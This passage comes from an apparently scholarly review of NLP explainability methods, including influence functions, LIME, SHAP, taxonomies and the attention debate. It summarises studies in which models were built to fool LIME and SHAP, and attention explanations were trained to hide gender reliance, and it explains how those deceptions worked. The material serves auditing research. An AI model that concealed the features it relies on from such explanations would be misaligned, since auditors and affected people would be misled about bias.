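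The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so 12 million weights give 144 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by estimating only its effect on one list of numbers at a time. Even with this shortcut, Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for one input, using a small version of BERT with most of its layers frozen. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the shortcut directly to 12 million weights in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, the numbers grew out of control, and they needed three fixes to stabilise the calculation.

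The derivation also assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training reached that point. Neither holds for a neural network. Koh and Liang found that the estimates were still informative for a small image classifier. Han and colleagues checked BERT by removing the tenth of the training data that most supported a prediction and retraining. Confidence in the prediction fell by 6.0% on sentiment and 11.6% on a task about whether one sentence implies another. Removing a random tenth lowered it by 1.7% on sentiment and barely changed it on the other task. This is evidence that the method can pick out a thousand influential examples at once, but weaker evidence that any one of them was decisive. Lyu and colleagues cite later work in which the accuracy of the estimates varied greatly with the network's depth and width and with the test input.

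TracIn, an alternative from 2020, avoids second derivatives. It compares the gradients of the training example and the test input at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues object that some checkpoints may differ a lot from the finished model, so the scores may not be faithful to the model that made the prediction. TracIn also fits the term "post-hoc" only loosely, because it requires saving checkpoints before training ends.

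### The case against treating them as one group

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models designed to hide a bias from these two methods. In the loan example Lyu and colleagues use to describe the design, one part of the model detects whether an input is a real application or an altered copy. The model uses a sensitive feature such as gender to decide real applications, and only harmless features for copies. LIME and SHAP base their explanations almost entirely on the model's outputs for altered copies. If the detector catches every copy, gender affects none of those outputs and its score is zero. Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and counted how often each feature ranked in LIME's and SHAP's top three. Figures reprinted in *SHLIME* (2025), a later attempt at a defence, show that the biased models fooled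 both methods.

This deception was deliberate, and ordinary models may not mislead LIME to the same degree. But it shows that scores from altered copies describe how the model behaves on those copies, and are informative about real inputs only to the extent that the two are similar. A plain gradient is less exposed to this trick because it comes from the real application, where the biased rule applies. However, gradients can be manipulated in another way. Lyu and colleagues cite work that drastically changed a model's gradients while hardly affecting its predictions. An auditor who knows only that a method is post-hoc doesn't know which of these attacks to worry about.

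For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. The figure shows that the problem is common, but not how large the conflicts were or which explanations were wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with developers controlling the amount of agreement. This would spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree on a false explanation. Explanation methods would also help shape the model, which makes it hard to call them post-hoc.

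Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, such as how the output responds to small changes in a feature.

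Functions of one input are enough to show why. The function from earlier, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and so do x/2 and x(2.5 − x). With a baseline of 0, any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give x = 2 a score of 1 for all three functions. But if x rises slightly from 2, the first function stays the same, x/2 rises and x(2.5 − x) falls. Someone who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help a loan application can't tell from the score, but could find out by running the model again with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once the user has stated a definite question.

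The theorem covers both integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals, and SHAP, which doesn't. So whether a method needs that access doesn't fully predict how it fails. Access still separates the four methods better than timing does, because all four are post-hoc.

### Different methods for different tasks

Defenders of these methods can reply that a method that fails at one task may still work well at another. Han and colleagues provide some evidence for this in their comparison of gradient-based word scores and influence functions, which used 50 sentiment examples and 30 sentence pairs from the same kind of test as the example of the doctor and the actor.

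Han and colleagues reasoned that removing the word that most supports a prediction should change which training examples are influential more than removing any other word would. This held on sentiment, where 65% of the most influential examples stayed the same after they removed the most supportive word, compared with 76% for the word that counted most against the prediction and 84% for a word in the middle. On sentence pairs, removing the word that counted most against the prediction changed more of the examples, with 33% staying the same, compared with 46% for the most supportive word. Han and colleagues concluded that the two methods are consistent on sentiment but could give very different explanations on sentence pairs.

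They think word scores suit tasks where the answer depends on individual words and are less useful when it depends on how words relate. In one case, BERT correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training examples that most supported this judgment included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself and other pairs that shared most of their words. This suggests the model relied on word overlap between the sentences. Scores for individual words could hardly have revealed this, because overlap depends on both sentences together.

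This reply is convincing within its scope, although it rests on 80 examples. It gives a reason to choose a method based on the question being asked, as Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend. But when two methods give the same word different scores, as LIME and Shapley values did for "mediocre", it helps only if the user can say which meaning of importance the task calls for. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* is more modest and treats explanations as one of several ways to check a model.

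### What access means now

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, its ability to work with any model was mainly a convenience, because people who wanted an explanation often had the model on their own computer. Many strong language models are now available only through a company's interface. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-5 and Gemini as proprietary, and LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 as open. Anyone with the hardware can compute gradients for an open model, but an outsider can only send text to a proprietary one and read what comes back.

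Even "outputs only" now covers two quite different situations. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each token of a prompt (a word or piece of a word) using only the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens:

score = log [P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with that token unknown)]

They average over everything in the vocabulary that could have stood in the token's place, with more weight on tokens that fit the surrounding prompt. Averaging instead of deleting the token avoids most of the broken sentences that LIME depends on. The method uses no gradients or weights and works on any model that generates text in this way, so it is black-box by the usual definition. But it needs probabilities for tokens the model didn't choose. Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to get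 when a model runs locally, as opposed to through a chatbot or a company's interface. They tested eight models on seven prompts.

| What the user can obtain | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Single-word removal, LIME and SHAP, with probabilities estimated by repeating each query |
| Probabilities of all possible next tokens | The same without repetition, and the score of Shilpika and colleagues |
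| The model's weights | Gradients and integrated gradients |
| Weights and training data | Influence functions |
| Training data and saved checkpoints | TracIn |

If LIME uses 500 altered copies of an input and each needs 20 runs to estimate a probability, one explanation takes 10,000 queries. Influence functions can't be used even on many open models, because they need the training data, which isn't released with the weights.

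More access to the model doesn't guarantee a better explanation, and there is little good evidence on how much it helps. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared methods on a small sentiment classifier and found that integrated gradients was stable, while SHAP's scores varied between runs and with the choice of background data. But the comparison was qualitative, and Kancharla judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words seemed likely to matter, which is closer to measuring plausibility.

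Limited access matters most for outside auditors, who may have only the interface. They have to rely on methods that query altered inputs, which are the methods that Slack and colleagues' models deceived. Shilpika and colleagues' score would be harder to fool in that way because it gives most weight to natural-looking prompts, but an auditor can't compute it without the probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues also describe the score as a measure of the text distribution that the model has learned, not as an account of how the model reaches its decisions.

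## Did the surveys mean the same thing by the same words?

The surveys only partly meant the same thing by the same words. They could agree on how to classify LIME because it runs after both training and prediction, and it scores one text at a time. Their definitions differed, which shows in how they classified methods that meet only some of these conditions.

### After the prediction or after training

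Danilevsky and colleagues call an explanation post-hoc if it takes an additional operation after the model has made its prediction, while Madsen and colleagues call a method post-hoc if it provides explanations after the model is trained. The second meaning seems more common. According to *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023), surveys in general contrast methods that work on trained models with methods whose explanations develop along with the model's parameters.

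A method can fit one of the two meanings but not the other. Suppose developers train the film-review classifier together with a second network, which takes each completed prediction and produces word scores for it. The scores come after the prediction, but nobody adds anything after training.

Even a single survey can put the same technique in two categories. Danilevsky and colleagues' table of methods lists gradient scores under both local post-hoc and local self-explaining. It does the same with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the input. Two papers led by Croce, from 2018 and 2019, both use LRP to pick out training examples as explanations, but the survey lists the first under post-hoc and the second under self-explaining.

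This is partly because the reviewers labelled papers, not methods, but the definition also allows both readings. Computing the gradient for "superb" takes a backward pass through the network after the classifier has output 0.90, which is an additional operation. But the survey counts a local explanation as self-explaining if it uses information that the model makes available while predicting, and the backward pass uses numbers the classifier computed on its way to 0.90. Under the training definition, gradients are clearly post-hoc because anyone can compute them for a trained network, and Madsen and colleagues list them as post-hoc.

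"After the prediction" also makes little sense for a global explanation. A tree fitted to imitate the classifier over thousands of reviews doesn't follow any particular prediction. Danilevsky and colleagues drop this condition from their definition of a global post-hoc explanation, which requires only additional operations. Søgaard (2022), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, argues that any taxonomy that crosses the two axes uses "post-hoc" in two senses, "post-inference" for local methods and "post-training" for global ones.

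The training definition also has borderline cases. Søgaard asks what to call a small classifier that reads a model's internal states and is trained during the last round of the model's own training. His real example is TracIn, which uses checkpoints saved during training. Madsen and colleagues discuss another borderline case, representer point selection, which splits a model's output into contributions from individual training examples. It works only if the model's final layer was trained with a penalty on large weights, so they say it could count as intrinsic. They still classify it as post-hoc because its inventors showed how to refit the final layer afterwards with little effect on the predictions. Strictly speaking, the explanation then describes the refitted model. The method is also an exception to one of the advantages that Madsen and colleagues claim for post-hoc methods, that they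 are guaranteed not to affect the model's performance.

Each survey uses the meaning that suits its purpose. Accountability requires methods that work on a finished model, while an end user who wants to know whether the explanation played any part in the prediction needs the other meaning. But neither survey uses its meaning consistently. In their section on written explanations, for example, Madsen and colleagues describe post-hoc methods as those that explain after a prediction.

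### Where local ends and global begins

Madsen and colleagues use "local" and "global" to classify explanations, while Søgaard uses them to classify methods. For example, LIME's scores for one review are local, but their average over 10,000 reviews describes the classifier in general. Madsen and colleagues count such combinations of local explanations as global and note that any local method could in principle supply them. Søgaard agrees that this is always possible but still considers LIME a local method.

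Averaging a word's scores across reviews can hide its influence. Suppose "not" scores +0.4 in half the reviews and −0.4 in the other half. Its average score is 0, although it mattered in every review, while the average size of its score, ignoring its sign, is 0.4. Someone who wants a global explanation has to decide which average to report, and LIME provides no basis for that choice.

Generalising from a few explanations is even riskier, and *ExSum* (2022) argues that this is how people arrive at most claims about a model's behaviour. It proposes turning each claim into a rule and testing it. One rule, generalised from the word "memorable" in film reviews, was that all words more positive than "memorable" have SHAP scores between 0.48 and 1. The rule held for only 3.1% of the words it covered. To be right 90% of the time, it needed a range from −0.01 to 1, which means little more than that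 positive words rarely count against a film.

Some explanations fall between local and global. *MeLIME* (2020) describes two variants of LIME that produce them. K-LIME divides a dataset into clusters and fits one linear model to each, while NormLIME combines many LIME explanations into a single explanation for a class. In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues call explanations for a group of inputs cohort explanations, and consider them less explored than local or global ones. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, also allows for an intermediate scope.

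LIME can move along this scale when the data are tables of numbers instead of text. *Regional Explanations* (2026) used a credit dataset with 1,000 cases and 20 variables to show that LIME's coefficients vary with the width of the neighbourhood around each case. For such data, LIME can sample from the whole range of possible cases, so a wide enough neighbourhood turns its linear model into an approximate global surrogate. This can't happen with a film review, because LIME samples only altered copies of that review, whatever the settings.

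### Training examples and concepts

Surveys disagree about whether explanations by training examples are local or global. Madsen and colleagues call them local, because each set of influential examples belongs to one input. Søgaard lists influence functions as local but TracIn and representer points as global. His 2021 book, *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, has a section on influential examples in a chapter on global methods and another in one on local methods.

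Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, call such explanations global. Their classifier has a local layer that scores phrases in the input and a global layer that retrieves the most similar phrases from the training data. In their example, a restaurant review, the local layer picks out "the good soup", and the global layer finds "great food" and "excellent taste". Both layers explain the same verdict on the same review. "Global" here describes where the explanation's material comes from, while in the surveys it describes how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. ("Influential" has also changed its meaning. The layer measures similarity between phrases, not what would happen without a training example.)

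The same influence method can also serve both purposes. To test such methods, researchers often mislabel a tenth of the training examples and check whether the method finds them. They measure each example's influence on itself, which ranks the whole training set but explains no particular prediction. Madsen and colleagues point out that people would seldom use the explanations this way.

Concept-based methods combine three levels: a sample of inputs, single inputs and a whole class. The best known, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), comes from work on images. For example, a person collects a sample of pictures with and without stripes, and a simple classifier learns to tell them apart from a network's internal states. TCAV then measures, for each zebra picture, whether shifting the internal state towards "striped" raises the network's score for "zebra", and reports one result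 for the whole class.

Madsen and colleagues give concepts their own level, between local and global. Søgaard and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) both call TCAV, a concept-based method, global. Søgaard also uses TCAV to argue against Danilevsky and colleagues' definition of a global explanation as one that doesn't depend on any particular input. A concept learned from many pictures is global in some sense, but what it reveals about any one picture depends on that picture.

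### Søgaard's objections to ten taxonomies

Søgaard examined ten taxonomies published between 2018 and 2021 and found that each was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies disagreed about four of them: LRP, LIME, influence functions and TCAV. One dissenting taxonomy is enough to count a method among the four, so the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. For example, all seven taxonomies that classified LIME called it local, and only one, by Das and colleagues, also called it global.

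His main example of redundancy involves model-agnostic methods, which work on any model. A self-explaining method has to be trained with its model and needs a suitable architecture, so it can't be model-agnostic. Every model-agnostic method must therefore be post-hoc, and a grid with both axes would always have an empty cell for methods that are model-agnostic and self-explaining. Molnar's chapter makes this true by definition, since it describes model-agnostic tools as those applied after training and says that interpreting a self-explaining model is always model-specific.

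Calling the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods "redundant" is a little strong. Model-agnostic methods are post-hoc, but many post-hoc methods work on only some models, and the distinction still separates LIME from gradients. A better objection is that the meaning of "model-specific" changes as models change. Søgaard asks how to classify a method that applies to every known model but not to every possible one.

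Most of his complaints about inconsistency concern lists that mix different kinds of things. A taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues lists "hidden semantics" next to rules and examples, but hidden semantics are part of the model being explained, while rules and examples are ways of presenting an explanation. Molnar's taxonomy separates explanations that are interpretable models from those that summarize features, but LIME's explanation is both because it is a linear model that consists entirely of feature scores. Another taxonomy is incomplete because it divides methods into those that use gradients and those that alter the input, which leaves out methods that do neither.

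At least one of Søgaard's complaints is inaccurate. Søgaard claims that Danilevsky and colleagues describe most attribution methods as global and post-hoc, but Danilevsky and colleagues' table classifies nearly all the papers on feature importance as local, and most of those as self-explaining.

### His replacement

Søgaard describes a method as a combination of up to three kinds of operation. A forward function runs inputs, possibly altered ones, through the model and reads the results at any layer. A backward function sends gradients or relevance scores from the output towards the input. An inductive function fits new parameters by minimising some measure of error over a sample of texts. Two rules then classify everything:

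- A method is global if and only if it includes an inductive function, and otherwise local.
- A method is backward if it includes a backward function, and otherwise forward.

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights, LIME, influence functions | Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP |
| Global | Probing classifiers, TCAV, surrogates fitted across a dataset | Pruning of individual weights to leave a simpler network |

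The rule no longer distinguishes post-hoc from self-explaining methods or refers to what an explanation covers. It classifies a method as global or not by how the method works, which settles some hard cases. TCAV is global because it fits a classifier to a sample, and representer points are global if they require refitting the final layer.

Other cases don't follow the rule. TracIn multiplies gradients at saved checkpoints and fits nothing new, yet Søgaard lists it as global. Elsewhere in the same paper he says explanations by training examples are necessarily local, which contradicts his listing of both TracIn and representer points as global. Influence functions also fit nothing new, so they are local under the rule. But he adds that local methods can work on a single input, whereas influence functions need the training set.

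Influence functions are also in the wrong column. Their formula multiplies gradients of the loss, which a network computes with a backward pass, so they are backward under the second rule. Moving them would make them a counterexample to one of Søgaard's general observations, that local backward methods always score features of the input, because influence functions score training examples. He describes that observation as empirical, though, not as derived from the definitions.

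Two reviewers of his book, *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, describe its distinction between local and global methods differently. Chrysostomou (2022) writes that a method is local if it can explain individual instances and global otherwise, which would make TracIn and representer points local. Yatsko (2024) describes global methods as typically training new parameters on larger samples, which is closer to the rule in the paper.

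### Can a local method be unfaithful?

Søgaard concludes from his rule that only global methods can be unfaithful. He calls a method faithful if the parameters it fits have zero error on representative data. A local method fits no parameters, so it has no fit that could be wrong, though people may misinterpret the quantity it takes from the model. A global method can at best be faithful to within the expected error of its fit.

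The conclusion depends on that definition. If faithfulness means how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a prediction, a gradient can be unfaithful. In the earlier example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, although the whole output is due to x. The 0 correctly describes the effect of tiny changes in x, but it is false as an account of what produced the output. Søgaard would call the second use a misinterpretation, and the distinction is useful because better fitting can't correct a misinterpretation. But word scores are an explanation only if someone makes a claim about them, such as that the high-scoring words led to the verdict, and that claim can be false even if the scores were computed exactly.

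For surrogates fitted across a dataset, his definition amounts to fidelity. This creates the opposite problem, since a surrogate counts as faithful if its predictions match the classifier's, however it reaches them.

LIME is a harder case because it fits a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues define the error they minimise as a measure of how "unfaithful" the linear model is near the text. Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of an inductive function, so his rule, taken literally, makes LIME global, but he lists it as local. Yatsko gives the book's reason: LIME works on altered copies of a single example and doesn't rely on a random sample. Søgaard could add this to his rule by requiring a representative sample of real texts. LIME would then be local, but it would still have a fitted component with an error.

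The earlier example, "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", shows how large that error can be. With the weights assumed there, LIME's fitted sum gives these probabilities of an unfavourable verdict:

| Words kept | Classifier | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both "mediocre" and "bad" | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| "Bad" only | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| "Mediocre" only | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.75 |

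The linear model is badly wrong about the sentence without either word, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent one negative word having nearly the same effect as two. So either LIME is global and Søgaard's list is wrong, or LIME is local and a local method can be unfaithful even by his own standard of error in the fit.

The second option seems better, since it matches how people use and test LIME. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) recommends measuring the error of LIME's fitted model around the input, around the nearest point where the explained model's prediction changes, and over the whole dataset. A low error around the input doesn't guarantee a low error overall. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly warn that features important near one input may not matter globally.

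### Why taxonomies differ

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, was less critical than Søgaard. He reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, mostly about machine learning in general, and found four ways of building a taxonomy, each suited to different readers.

| Basis of the taxonomy | Example of a category | Readers it suits |
|---|---|---|
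| How a method extracts information | Altering the input | Developers of new methods |
| What it produces | Feature importance | People choosing a method for an application |
| Separate conceptual axes | Local or global | People who want an overview of the field |
| A mixture of these | Visual explanation | Newcomers |

Some disagreements between taxonomies are only verbal. Different papers list LIME under surrogate models, explanation by simplification, and feature importance, but "simplification" is another name for building a surrogate. Others are real. One taxonomy says that DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, works by perturbing the input and that integrated gradients doesn't, while another says the reverse. A classification can also depend on which version of a method is taken as standard, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) acknowledges for its DeepLIFT and LRP entries.

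Speith criticizes mixed taxonomies most, though he recommends them to newcomers for their broad coverage. They typically list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side, as if each method belonged to only one. LIME plausibly belongs to all four, because it builds a simpler surrogate model, scores features, can display the scores as highlighting and explains one prediction.

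He makes three recommendations. The first is a combined taxonomy with separate axes for stage (whether explainability is built in or added after training), scope, functioning, result and output format. A method may have several labels on the same axis. LIME, for example, would be both a surrogate model and a measure of feature relevance. Whether a method works on any model becomes a subdivision of post-hoc, which removes Søgaard's empty cell. He also suggests that fidelity to the model could be another axis. The second recommendation is a searchable database that applies this taxonomy to as many methods as possible. The third is decision trees for choosing a method, starting with whether the user already has a model or is still designing one.

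Søgaard wants categories that never overlap, so that a result about one category applies to everything in it. Speith accepts overlap in exchange for a description people can use. Speith's approach works better for the methods discussed here, because LIME and TCAV each have several properties that Søgaard's scheme treats as mutually exclusive. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* still lists "example-based" as an alternative to "local scope" and "global scope", and puts counterfactuals under it, although a counterfactual for a film review explains a single prediction.

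Even when a method can have several labels, surveys can disagree about what each label means. Speith's stage axis uses "post-hoc" for methods that explain a model after training, so the gradient papers that Danilevsky and colleagues classify as self-explaining would have to be relabelled "post-hoc" to enter his database.

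## Did attention weights belong among the self-explaining methods?

Attention weights belonged among the self-explaining methods if timing was the only criterion, because a model with attention computes them while making its prediction, with no extra step. But they don't account for the prediction the way a path through a decision tree does, and several experiments in 2019 showed that they can reveal little about it.

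### How attention works

Attention combines many internal states into one. First an encoder, the part of the network that reads the text, turns each word into a state h, which is a list of numbers. A scoring function learned in training then gives each state a score s. The model converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to add up the states:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

h = Σ αᵢhᵢ

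The final layer makes its prediction from this sum. Take the three-word review "thin but superb", and suppose that each state is a single number, positive if it favours a favourable verdict. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) With states of −2, 0 and 3 and weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the sum is

0.2 × (−2) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 3 = 1.7

which the final layer converts into a probability of 0.85. The weight of 0.7 on "superb" looks like a good explanation, and here it is one, because each state depends only on its own word.

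Most encoders mix information from different words before the attention step. A recurrent network that reads the text in both directions carries information from word to word, so its state for "but" may already reflect "superb". Suppose this mixing makes the three states 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8. The prediction is still 0.85, but changing the weights would now barely affect it.

| Weights on "thin", "but", "superb" | Probability, separate states | Probability, mixed states |
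|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 (original) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 ("superb" removed, the rest rescaled) | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 0, 1, 0 (everything on "but") | 0.50 | 0.83 |

A heatmap of the original weights would look the same in both cases, with "superb" highlighted. But in the second case, the 0.7 is a weight on the state at the position of "superb", which contains some information from every word.

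In a transformer, attention itself mixes information between words. Each layer replaces every word's state with a new one built from weighted sums of all the states, and the next layer does the same with the new states. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of weights called heads. For a nine-word review, it produces 144 grids of 81 weights, or more than 11,000 numbers.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each state in BERT. A word's median contribution to the state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed the most at 30% of positions. These percentages measure sensitivity to small changes, so they are only a rough guide to what a state contains. A simple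 learned transformation could still recover 93% of the input words from the last layer's states.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output doesn't determine its weights when a text has sufficiently more tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT). In general, infinitely many sets of weights then produce exactly the same output. The table's right-hand column shows a similar result, except that the outputs there are only nearly the same.

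### Where the surveys put attention

Danilevsky and colleagues gave attention as an example of a local self-explaining method, though their table of methods also lists it under global post-hoc explanations. They wrote that "the jury is still out" on how much attention explains. Madsen and colleagues also treated attention as self-explaining, but noted that claims of inherent interpretability need checking and that papers checking attention had reached contradictory conclusions.

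By 2024, attention had moved from the self-explaining category to the post-hoc one. Lyu and colleagues file it under the analysis of a model's internal structures, a family they label post-hoc and white-box. This is odd by their own definition, since they call an explanation built-in if it appears at the same time as the prediction, as the weights do. But their example shows why "post-hoc" is also reasonable. To explain why BERT calls "This movie is great. I love it" positive, they display the attention weights from BERT's special classification token in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the layer's heads. Among the ordinary words, "great" and "love" have the highest weights. The model computed all these weights during the prediction, but a person chose the layer, the token and the averaging afterwards. A model with only one set of weights, as in the three-word example, doesn't require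 these choices.

### The debate of 2019 and 2020

The debate that divided the surveys was mostly about recurrent networks with a single layer of attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

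First they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient. They measured agreement between the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews τ averaged 0.37, so the rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On posts about baseball or hockey τ was about 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

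Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients also have flaws, so a low τ doesn't show which ranking is wrong. The jump in τ with the simpler encoder is more informative. It suggests that mixing causes much of the disagreement, and makes it less likely that the low values are just noise from the many unimportant words in a text.

The second test kept the states fixed and changed only the weights. One review complained about "a waste of time", and the model put a lot of weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was favourable. A search found very different weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that also gave 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. When a patient had diabetes, a few words clearly indicated it, and moving weight off them did change the prediction.

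Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the states that attention combines, leaving aside the words. Using models that sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed, much as in the second row of the table above. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the class.

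Serrano and Smith then removed weights from the top of the ranking downwards until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They also ranked the states by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight. In each of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder claim than the one in Jain and Wallace's title.

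Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative attention weights. The component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any model would produce the replacements. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be true.

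Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed learned attention weights. They set all the weights to be equal and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. On two news datasets the score barely changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped both datasets as uninformative for the debate. On the diabetes dataset it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

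Next they trained whole models to match the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the originals. This worked, though the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. To test whether the new weights were as good as the old ones, they imposed each set on a simple network that processes every word in isolation. The table gives that network's F1 scores.

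| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with its own on all four datasets, so the original weights carry information about which words are useful for the task. But that doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. Weights taken from a dictionary of emotional words might also help a simple network classify film reviews, although the dictionary played no part in the original model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that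 their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed what could go wrong in an audit. They trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in a dataset they had adjusted so that gender was a strong clue. During training they added a penalty

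−λ log(1 − m)

where m is the total weight on gendered words such as "she" and "Mr", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is zero when those words get no weight and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

In a recurrent model, the penalty cut the weight on gendered words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Three graduate students then looked at predictions with the highly weighted words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown ordinary attention and none when shown the manipulated weights. They rated the manipulated highlighting almost as trustworthy as the ordinary highlighting (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00).

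The first biography task leaves some doubt about how much the model used gender, because a version without access to the gendered words still reached 93.3% accuracy. A second task, which is more conclusive, was to label biographies as male or female, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. Accuracy was 63.3% with the pronouns hidden. With them visible it was 100%, even when the penalty had reduced their attention weight to almost zero.

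Pruthi and colleagues also worked out how this was possible. When they set the remaining weight on the pronouns to exactly zero, the recurrent model still got over 99% right, because its encoder had already copied the information into neighbouring states. A model without an encoder fell to about 50%. That model had used a different trick, which was to make the pronouns' states larger. (A weight of 0.01 on a state of 300 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a state of 3.)

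These results show that a low attention weight on a word is no evidence that a model ignores it. They don't show that attention usually hides gender bias, because nobody trains an ordinary model with such a penalty. The penalty also reduced the recurrent model's accuracy on a version of the film-review task from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT lost almost no accuracy.

### Asking for something else

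Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone was using attention as an explanation. They observed that the goal in most of the papers was to tell a developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Gradient methods and word removal were designed to measure this, and they typically account for the whole computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe one point along the way. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since gradients take one line of code and one extra pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients instead of using the gradients themselves.

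This is a good reason to choose a different method, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are faithful. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular method, and they say that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense. They accept that attention is worth studying for its own sake and that it may help with other goals. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster when shown attention that had been trained with human guidance.

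Defenders of attention had a better case in translation, where the model must find the right source word for each word it writes. Bastings and Filippova report that making the weights equal substantially harms a translation model, while random weights hardly affect text classification. Pruthi and colleagues' results fit this. Their English–German model scored 24.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Reducing the weight on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered the score only to 23.7, but reducing it to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6. Translation clearly depends more on attention than review classification does. Even so, Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study in which gradient-based methods were better than attention at identifying which words translate each other.

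### Attention in current transformers

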